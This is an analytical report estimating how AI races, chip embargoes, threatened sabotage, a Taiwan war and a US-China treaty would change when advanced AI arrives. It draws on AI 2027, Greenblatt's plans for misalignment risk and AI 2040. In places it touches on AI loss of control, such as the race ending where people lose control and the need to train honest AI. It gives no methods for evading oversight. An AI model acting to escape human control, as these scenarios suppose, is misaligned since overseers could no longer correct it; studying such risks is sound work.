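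In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain recovers because the US government gives it most of the computing power of five American competitors, leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent, its Chinese rival. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent. The two governments discuss a mutual slowdown in December but take no action, and they agree on a treaty only in July 2028, after superintelligence has arrived.

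| Milestone | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI as good as Agent-4 was in October 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| Superintelligence | around the end of 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | by mid-2028 | announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | projected for mid-2028 |
| AI and robots do almost everything | late 2029 | a few years after 2029 |

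Slowing down alone delays superintelligence by only four or five months. In the slowdown ending, the robots arrive about six months earlier, because both countries start their zones before superintelligence arrives instead of after it. The countries keep competing in manufacturing even though the leading company has paused its research.

These differences are not estimates of what a slowdown would do. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they considered it more plausible, then looked for a story with the same starting point in which people stay in control. They say that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe, which is a much larger uncertainty than the gap between the endings.

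### A model of speed and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyse the committee's dilemma in general terms in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions cost speed, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

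> capability − safety level

The probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals that team's safety level. An unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as *s* is no higher than

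> Δ / *e*

With a margin of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

The average risk also depends on the number of teams, what they know and how much their capabilities vary. The table shows the risk at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

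| What teams know | Two teams, maximum capability 1 | Five teams, maximum 1 | Two teams, maximum 2 | Five teams, maximum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill. The risk is lower when skill varies more, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. The risk is also higher when teams know each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are almost level will give up nearly all their precautions, whereas teams that know nothing about capabilities have to choose a safety level that makes sense on average.

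The model predicts how much safety the teams give up, but it has no variable for time. Calculating how much time a race saves would require knowing how long full precautions take, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. If they took two years, for example, a leader with a safety level of 0.2 would spend about five months on them, and the race would save about 19 months.

### How long a leader can afford to slow down

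A simple limit applies to any developer that wants to slow down without falling behind. It has to reach each level of AI no later than its rival. If nothing changes, the rival gets there later by exactly the length of the lead, so the longest delay the leader can afford is

> the lead + any delay on the rival's side

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the runner-up plus whatever safety the runner-up keeps. At maximum enmity the runner-up keeps none, so the leader's safety level equals its margin.

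The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. A leading American developer whose only competitors were Chinese could therefore delay by about seven months without falling behind, if China kept its usual pace. It could delay by a year if China also fell five months behind that pace for its own reasons.

Seven months is a rough figure because companies do not reveal everything they have. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think the real gap was wider, since OpenAI probably had a similar model in-house for months before releasing o1. The lead will also have changed by the time a developer wants to use it. In the scenario, it shrinks from six months to two before the committee votes, largely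 because of theft.

The nearest competitor may not be Chinese. The scenario places OpenBrain's rivals in general three to nine months behind. If an American company were three months behind, OpenBrain could delay by only three months without losing its lead, even if China were willing to wait longer. This is why the government in the slowdown ending has to take over the American competitors' computing power before it can protect the lead.

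In AI 2027, OpenBrain's delay is roughly as long as its lead over DeepCent allows. OpenBrain starts with a two-month lead, and cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, which adds roughly three weeks to the lead over three months. OpenBrain gets back to its October level in January, about three months late, and has no lead left.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates how much time different levels of political will could provide.

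| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | enough for a strong international agreement | about 10 years |
| B | the American government makes a longer lead a top security priority | 1–3 years |
| C | the leading company will spend much of its lead, with little government help | a lead of 2–9 months |
| D | the leading company will not slow down much, though some of its staff work on the problem | little or none |

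The current seven-month lead falls within the range for Plan C. Plan B needs a longer lead, so the government would first have to speed up its own side, slow China down, or both. If it sped up, part of the time it later spent on safety would only offset the earlier acceleration. Advanced AI might then arrive no later than it would have without the plan, though developers would spend more of that time on precautions.

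### What companies would do anyway

Much of the speed in *AI 2027* has little to do with China. OpenBrain wants to beat its American competitors as well as DeepCent, and private companies pay for its data centres. In the scenario, annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion before either government makes AI a top priority. Cunningham and colleagues describe a commercial loop that needs no government help. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the AI. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening in individual companies.

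It is also unclear to what extent China is racing. Mateusz argues in an early 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis that AI is one of many priorities for the Chinese Communist Party, which appears more interested in particular applications than in AGI. An American congressional commission had recently recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report cited no evidence that China intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project's review more than a year later also found no all-out Chinese effort.

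Mateusz warns that an American crash programme meant to win a race to advanced AI could instead start one, as the American atomic bomb prompted the Soviet Union to build its own. The first effect might then be to shorten the American lead, leaving less time to slow down, rather than to speed up progress at the frontier. Racing could even delay advanced AI if a huge public programme failed and the disappointment drove funding away from more promising research.

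A race is more likely to shorten the time substantially when a company would otherwise stop. If the company's only rivals are commercial, its board can ask the government to slow every company down, but a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to refuse. In *AI 2027*, that fear decides the October vote on whether to slow down, although the vote changes the date of superintelligence by only a few months. The effect would be much larger if the alternative to racing were a delay of several years that both countries observed.

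### How strong the research feedback loop is

A race would save far more time if AI research were about to enter what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements to the algorithms.

The loop sustains acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

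> return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. The return to research, for example, is how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. The product of these elasticities may not exceed 1 even if research is fully automated, because good ideas could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

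To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would give the loop about 60% of the required strength.

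A feedback loop too weak to accelerate without additional inputs still amplifies whatever a race adds. At 60% strength, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the strength stayed at 60%, extra chips and researchers would have 2.5 times the effect on algorithms that they would have without the loop. The factor would be 5 at 80% strength and 10 at 90%. Countries would therefore gain more from racing as the loop strengthened, well before it could accelerate on its own.

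METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. By the same arithmetic, a loop at 50% strength could eventually double the pace and then accelerate no further. The estimate is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold, though it does not rule out one above it.

The 9% figure is a rough calculation from reported speed-ups, and Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the effect has been growing. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exists on that last item.

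Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process almost free would nearly halve the total cost, but further progress would then depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Governments can relieve some bottlenecks by paying for more chips. These matter a great deal because about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Governments would find it harder to buy good judgement about what to study, or data on work that nobody has recorded.

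The acceleration could also remain narrow, creating the bottleneck that people with long timelines expect. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but still need years to master most other work.

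## How embargoes, sabotage and war could lengthen it

The feedback loop in AI research depends on chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Taiwan produces 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, according to Insurance Journal (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, earns 70% of all revenue from making chips to other firms' designs, and its customers include Nvidia. A state that wants to slow a rival can refuse to sell it chips, or the minerals and machines needed to make them. In a war, it can also block ports and destroy factories or power stations. This could delay advanced AI for both sides, even if the conflict made their governments want it more.

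### What a chip shortage does to progress

An embargo acts directly on only the first factor in effective compute:

> effective compute = quantity of computing × efficiency of algorithms

If computing power grows 4-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. An embargo matters less when algorithms improve faster.

Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. Most of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite are between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

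For illustration, suppose that AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute before it can do nearly all work. The true figure is unknown.

| Illustrative case | Computing, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 4x | 3x | 2.8 |
| Chips run short | 1.5x | 3x | 4.6 |
| Chips run short and algorithms slow down | 1.5x | 2x | 6.3 |

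The 4-fold growth is realistic for a leading developer. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

If algorithms improved 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the chip shortage would delay the rise by eight months instead of 22. The rise would take 1.9 years with plenty of chips and 2.6 years with the shortage.

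### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Algorithms would probably slow down in a shortage, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and his co-authors built a model of this. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half of the time. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as the computing for experiments allows, with good ideas getting harder to find. The result is a simple proportion:

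> growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing

If the growth rate of computing halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. In the illustrative case above, computing grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 4-fold. It therefore doubles 0.58 times a year instead of twice, and everything proceeds at 29% of the normal pace. Algorithms then improve only 1.4-fold a year, and the 1,000-fold rise takes 9.5 years.

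To check part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two language model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms stay the same and only the amount of training changes. Time horizons rose with computing in much the same proportion in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, though they levelled off somewhat at the top. They consider this result consistent with their theory but not decisive. Because it held algorithms fixed, the comparison also could not test the most important assumption, that better algorithms require more chips.

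Their forecast concerns a financial slowdown, not a war. It uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than if computing had kept growing at its earlier pace. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. A conflict that began in 2028 would likewise have little effect on what AI could already do by then, and would mostly postpone the harder work that came after.

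The model assumes there is no loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more computing. In a variant with human researchers, halving the growth of computing alone still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. METR's own researchers expected a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they predicted that limits on computing would slow progress "somewhat" and that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. They also thought AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. For the shortage in the example, the better guess is 4.6 years if AI researchers turn out to be good at getting more from each experiment, and closer to 9.5 years if experiments remain the bottleneck.

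### What the United States and China restrict

The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 it both loosened and tightened the limits. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application. BIS also set ceilings on performance and memory speed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions, including a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity shipped to American customers. A House committee later released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

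In November the government moved to restrict the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its stated aim was to stop them from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips, a tiny amount for a developer of frontier AI. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

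China also limits imports of the H200, to encourage its companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without publicly giving a reason. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the controls in The Cairo Review, China had retaliated by May of that year with measures that included bans on critical minerals and rare earths. The essay warned that electric car makers might have to stop production, and a similar shortage could delay the production of robots.

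### How much computing China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing range from about a twentieth to about a seventh, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* brings together later work on where chips ended up and how many were smuggled into China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a total based on the supply of chips with one based on estimates of how much computing China's AI companies need.

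| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | just over 5% of the world's AI computing |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | about 10%, against 72% in the United States |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | smuggled chips only | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
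| ChinaTalk, supply | legal, smuggled and domestic chips, and Western cloud services | about 2.7 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk, demand | the computing that China's AI workloads need | about 2.8 million H100-equivalents |

The figures are fairly consistent. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's openly bought chips would then come to about 1 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings China's share to 8 or 9% of the world total. ChinaTalk's higher totals, which also include rented computing, would bring it to about 14%, if they refer to roughly the same date as the other figures.

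Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### Whether the controls delayed Chinese models

The delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe a China without the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes Chinese models catching up on benchmarks even as the United States kept a large advantage in chips. DeepSeek's strong models of late 2024 and early 2025 prove that Chinese developers could build advanced AI despite the controls. The Cairo Review essay treats them as proof that the controls had failed, but the developers might have built them sooner with more chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Clark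 is not neutral, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls.

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China. By a rough calculation, that gap equals nine to ten months of progress if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and about six months if it grows 40-fold. The AI Futures Project's estimated lag of about seven months falls within that range, so a shortage of chips could explain all of it.

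The controls are only one cause of that shortage. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in an open market. Beijing's limits on imports add to the shortage. So far the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. If the delay were several years, China would now be far ahead of the United States without the controls, and little other evidence suggests that.

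Individual policy changes have even smaller effects. If all 879,000 approved chips reached China and each matched an H100, they would add about a third to ChinaTalk's lower total. At the same growth rates, that increase equals four to six weeks of progress.

The controls barely affect when someone first builds advanced AI, because they slow the country in second place. They might bring that date forward slightly, since chips that cannot go to China are available to American buyers. If all of China's share had gone to American developers instead, those developers would have about 14% more computing and be about three weeks further along. The controls could do more to delay the automation of China's economy, since companies there also need chips to run AI, whoever developed it.

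### A blockade or war over Taiwan

Losing Taiwan's factories would slow every country, including the leader in AI. Insurance Journal puts the industries that use chips as a direct input at 5.3% of the world's output, or almost $6 trillion. That is the output exposed to a loss of chips, rather than an estimate of war damage. Manufacturers could reduce the loss by using stocks and buying some chips elsewhere, but a war would also disrupt shipping and finance.

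The delay to AI depends on how many chips the world loses and for how long. In the illustrative estimates below, the world's stock of AI chips would have grown 3.3-fold a year in peacetime, the rate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The conflict removes Taiwan's 62% share of new advanced chips, and the remaining factories keep their output constant until Taiwan's production returns or others replace it. Growth then resumes at its old rate. In one column, algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year throughout. In the other, their improvement slows in proportion to the slowdown in computing, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

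| Illustrative disruption | Delay if algorithms keep pace | Delay if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| One-year blockade of Taiwan | 3 months | 6 months |
| One year without any new AI chips | 6 months | 12 months |
| Factories destroyed, replaced after 3 years | 12 months | 23 months |
| Factories destroyed, replaced after 5 years | 22 months | 43 months |

Even a blockade that stopped all new chips for a year would delay AI by at most a year, because existing chips would keep working. Destroying the factories would delay AI much longer, because the stock of chips would grow only about 1.5-fold a year for the first three years.

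The 62% may be too low, because it covers advanced logic chips in general and AI chips may depend more heavily on Taiwan. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* says TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Factories elsewhere might also stop for lack of Taiwanese parts. But factories that survived would try to expand, which would shorten the delays in the table.

The three and five years are assumptions, and the real time to replace Taiwan's capacity is very uncertain. TSMC has one plant running in Arizona, but *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* says the site is far from being able to substitute for Taiwan, with unsolved problems including training, permits and suppliers. Expertise may be harder to replace than buildings. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, notes that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers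 and in knowledge that only a few people hold. If those people died or could not leave Taiwan, new factories might take years to match the old ones.

It is also unclear which side would lose more. According to the essay, a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry but do less damage to production in mainland China, which an enemy could hardly stop without bombing. Epoch AI, however, has traced chips through the wider economy and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Both could be right, since China might keep more of its own chip factories and still suffer more in the industries that rely on imported chips.

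War might delay the use of AI even more than its development. Researchers can keep using the chips already in data centres, but every new robot needs new chips. Taiwan is also a major producer of the older kinds of chip used in cars and industrial machines. After a war, a country could therefore have AI capable of running a factory but be unable to build the robots the factory would need.

A war far from Taiwan would probably matter much less. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* explains that Qatar produces around a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. Even so, in April Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) tentatively judged that a long crisis probably would not derail the growth of AI computing,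 though it could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hostile states might also hold each other back without fighting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

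Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that builds superintelligence would have every other state at its mercy if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to act early, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals could stop such a project because AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They estimate that an underground data centre, which would offer some protection, takes three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that a project of this kind could cost several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that a state that understands this will not start a project it expects to lose.

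Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in this situation, and that it may lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. They would strengthen it with clear warnings about how each side would respond, data centres far from cities, and inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

The length of the delay from the stalemate depends on what the threats prevent. Their main target is AI research that runs without people. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that such research could fit a decade of progress into one year, even if it were only ten times as fast as human research. If the threats stopped only this kind of research, the same progress would take ten years instead of one. Companies could meanwhile keep using the AI they had, so the economy might become highly automated before anyone built superintelligence.

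One objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that sabotage would slow AI progress without stopping it for good. Simple arithmetic supports this. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, a developer that lost half of its chips would fall only about three months behind, provided it could buy replacements. To cause a longer delay, a rival would have to strike repeatedly or also cut off the supply of chips. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, cyberattacks slow the Chinese company by only about a quarter.

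A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but only if it remains credible. If developers learned to protect their projects against everything short of missiles, only the threat of a missile strike would still be credible. *Against racing to AGI* calls that situation dangerously unstable, because a government would have to choose between risking a war and letting its rival go ahead. Lesser attacks could also escalate into war.

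It is also hard to know when to act, because AI improves gradually and better algorithms do not show up on satellite images the way a new data centre does. The Cairo Review essay warns that uncertainty about how close a rival was to AGI could prompt an attack on data centres, or lead Beijing to move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Deterrence would then fail by causing the war whose delays are estimated in the table above.

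*Against racing to AGI* nevertheless counts deterrence among the promising strategies, because it would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. There is little sign that fear of sabotage is slowing anyone yet, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 does not allow for such an effect. The delay from deterrence is the most uncertain in this section. If deterrence begins to work, the delay could last for a few months or for decades, depending on how long each side can monitor and sabotage the other's projects.

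### Mobilisation and looser rules

War also gives governments the power to speed up AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP. They describe a proposal to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government direct industry, to send AI chips to a single national project. Governments at war could waive permits and tests, and firms might automate faster to replace workers who had become soldiers.

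In the first year or so, mobilisation could outweigh the shortage of chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were less than a tenth of the world total, while five American companies, including Google and Microsoft, owned about 70%. A government could therefore triple the leading developer's computing power by taking chips from other users. If that computing power would have grown 3.3-fold a year in peacetime, the extra chips would offset the loss of all new chips for about 11 months, or the loss of only Taiwan's 62% for about 20 months. After that, the developer would have less computing power than in peacetime, and the gap would widen until new factories opened.

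Seizing chips works only once, and it leaves everyone else short. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers would lose computing they could have used to automate, so a faster research project could mean slower adoption. Money and emergency powers would do little to relieve the shortage. The quick conversion of car plants in *AI 2027* depends on chips and machine tools, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply of both. Waiving permits for data centres saves no time if there are no chips to put in them. Waiving permits for chip factories could help, since permits are one of the problems in Arizona, but the factories would still need trained engineers.

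War would also put existing chips at risk. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* notes that both Russia and Ukraine treated data centres as strategic targets from the first day of their war. An enemy that destroyed two thirds of a government's pooled computing would cancel the gain from tripling it.

Any acceleration would come before the delay, because a government can reassign chips in weeks but replacing a chip industry takes years. How long each effect would last is less certain. A war that ended within a few months and spared Taiwan's factories might bring advanced AI forward, particularly if governments kept spending afterwards. After a long war, the delay could shrink once production recovered, because countries that had built their own chip factories out of fear would have more of them than peacetime demand would have justified.

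## How an agreement would slow AI down

War and embargoes slow AI by leaving developers short of chips, whereas an international agreement could let developers keep their chips but limit how they use them. The most detailed account of such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

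The AI Futures Project recommends the scenario rather than predicting it, and its members give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo. The dates after 2029 are the project's forecasts of what would happen if the agreement were made. Its members assume that the American government makes good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and try to cheat when they would benefit.

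### From the deal to superintelligence

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario chapter by chapter, using the text as it stood in early October. The table's right-hand column comes from an alternative branch of the scenario, in which companies race at nearly full speed.

| Year | With the agreement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | China accepts an American proposal; companies declare their chips and pause training | companies keep racing |
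| 2030 | research restarts under shared rules | Automated Coder early in the year, Top-Expert-Dominating AI late in the year |
| 2031 | AI improves within the human range | superintelligence early in the year |
| 2032 | American output grows by about 50%; robot production takes off | – |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable | – |
| 2038 | researchers have standard methods for training honest AI | – |
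| 2040 | regulators loosen the limits, and developers move on to superintelligence | – |

The race branch puts superintelligence in early 2031, slightly later than the default date of 2030, so the agreement adds nine or ten years.

An agreement would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by much less, four or five years, from late 2030 to 2035. This earlier milestone matters more for capability time because AI at that level can already do almost any desk work a person could do.

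All of these delays depend on governments signing the agreement in time. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before the first Automated Coder. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, a deal in 2029 would come after AI had taken over AI research, possibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Governments could sign earlier, but they would have less time to prepare ways to check on each other.

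### Registering the chips

The plan begins with hardware because it is hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them are visible from space. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chip factories are easier to regulate than factories that make the sedative Xanax, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them. According to the essay, the rules would make AI chips one of the most annoying industries in America to work in, but would have little effect on anybody else.

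In the first year of the deal, any company that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, would declare them. Chip factories and other suppliers would declare their sales. Analysts in many countries would compare the lists, and each government would send inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, the register would cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing (about 2,800 H100-equivalents). At most 100,000 companies could have that much, and the actual number would be far lower because a handful of firms own most of the chips.

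Analysts still cannot trace about 1% of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners have scrapped the chips. Inspectors later find half of these chips in data centres that they identify from satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

All new training stops during this year. Companies can keep serving customers with their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to detect any new training. A complete halt is a crude rule, but it is much easier to check than a limit on how capable a new model may be. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more, which is modest by the industry's standards.

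The chips then move to licensed data centres that both governments audit, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario. Other auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go there too. Alexander thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, slightly fewer than in the scenario, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The equipment for monitoring research inside these data centres does not exist yet, and he expects it to take one or two years to prepare.

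### Raising the ceiling together

When research restarts in 2030, the same companies train and sell the models, but the two governments cap the models' capability. They raise the cap at the same rate and at the same time, so neither country gains a lead when it rises, and neither has to hurry for fear of the other. Before developing a more capable model, a developer has to present a safety case, a documented argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe.

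Developers must also publish nearly everything about how they train their models, although conversations with customers stay private. Rival companies and outside researchers can then warn about dangerous methods. Companies also have less commercial reason to race, because a company that has to share each new algorithm gains little by finding it first. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and none can pull far ahead.

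Some readers of the plan doubt that publication would slow research. They point out that researchers gave away many of the field's greatest advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If scientists publish out of curiosity or for prestige, they will keep looking for better algorithms even without secrets to sell, and each discovery will spread faster. To prevent this, the plan relies on regulators to ask developers to improve their models mainly through larger training runs.

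That preference exists because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm. The agreement holds back one factor in effective compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and lets the other, the quantity of computing, keep growing. The threshold for the register implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029. Hamamoto puts the total at 60 billion by 2034, which means growth of about 2.9-fold a year, slightly below the 3.3-fold rate of recent years.

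A shortage of chips therefore causes almost none of the delay in this scenario. Developers have more than 200 times as much computing power in 2034 as when the deal began, and only the rules stop them from using it to race. This makes a breakdown more dangerous every year, so the plan requires the new data centres to be easy to destroy if the deal collapses.

### An automated economy before superintelligence

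The pause in 2035 limits how capable each AI can be, but not how many there are. 80,000 Hours describes AI workers at this stage as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. The economy grows along with that population. The figures below come from Hamamoto and from *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic online review of the scenario.

| Year | Growth of American output | Share of labour done by AI and robots, by value | Americans in paid work | Yearly dividend per American adult |
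|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | about 50% | about 20% | – | $45,000 |
| 2033 | just over 80% | – | 52% | – |
| 2035 | just over 80% | about 85% | – | about $1 million |
| 2038 | just over 80% | – | 17% | – |

The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year", meaning that output nearly doubles each year while the growth rate stays at 80–85%. The phrase is easy to misread as saying that the growth rate itself doubles. If it did, starting from 50% in 2032, output would rise 30-fold in the next three years, compared with about sixfold at a steady 80%.

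Employment figures for the scenario vary, possibly because the AI Futures Project has revised the text several times. In the July interview, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto, reading the scenario in October, found 17% for 2038. In both versions, more than four in five Americans have no paid work by the late 2030s. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, even when they assumed very capable AI by 2030.

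In the scenario, people without jobs live on the citizen's dividend, which the American government funds with fees for permits to run robots and AI chips. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs around $200,000. If every robot needed a permit at that price, the permits would be worth $16 trillion. A dividend of $45,000 for roughly 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion, so the fees could plausibly pay for it if firms were as desperate for robots as the scenario assumes.

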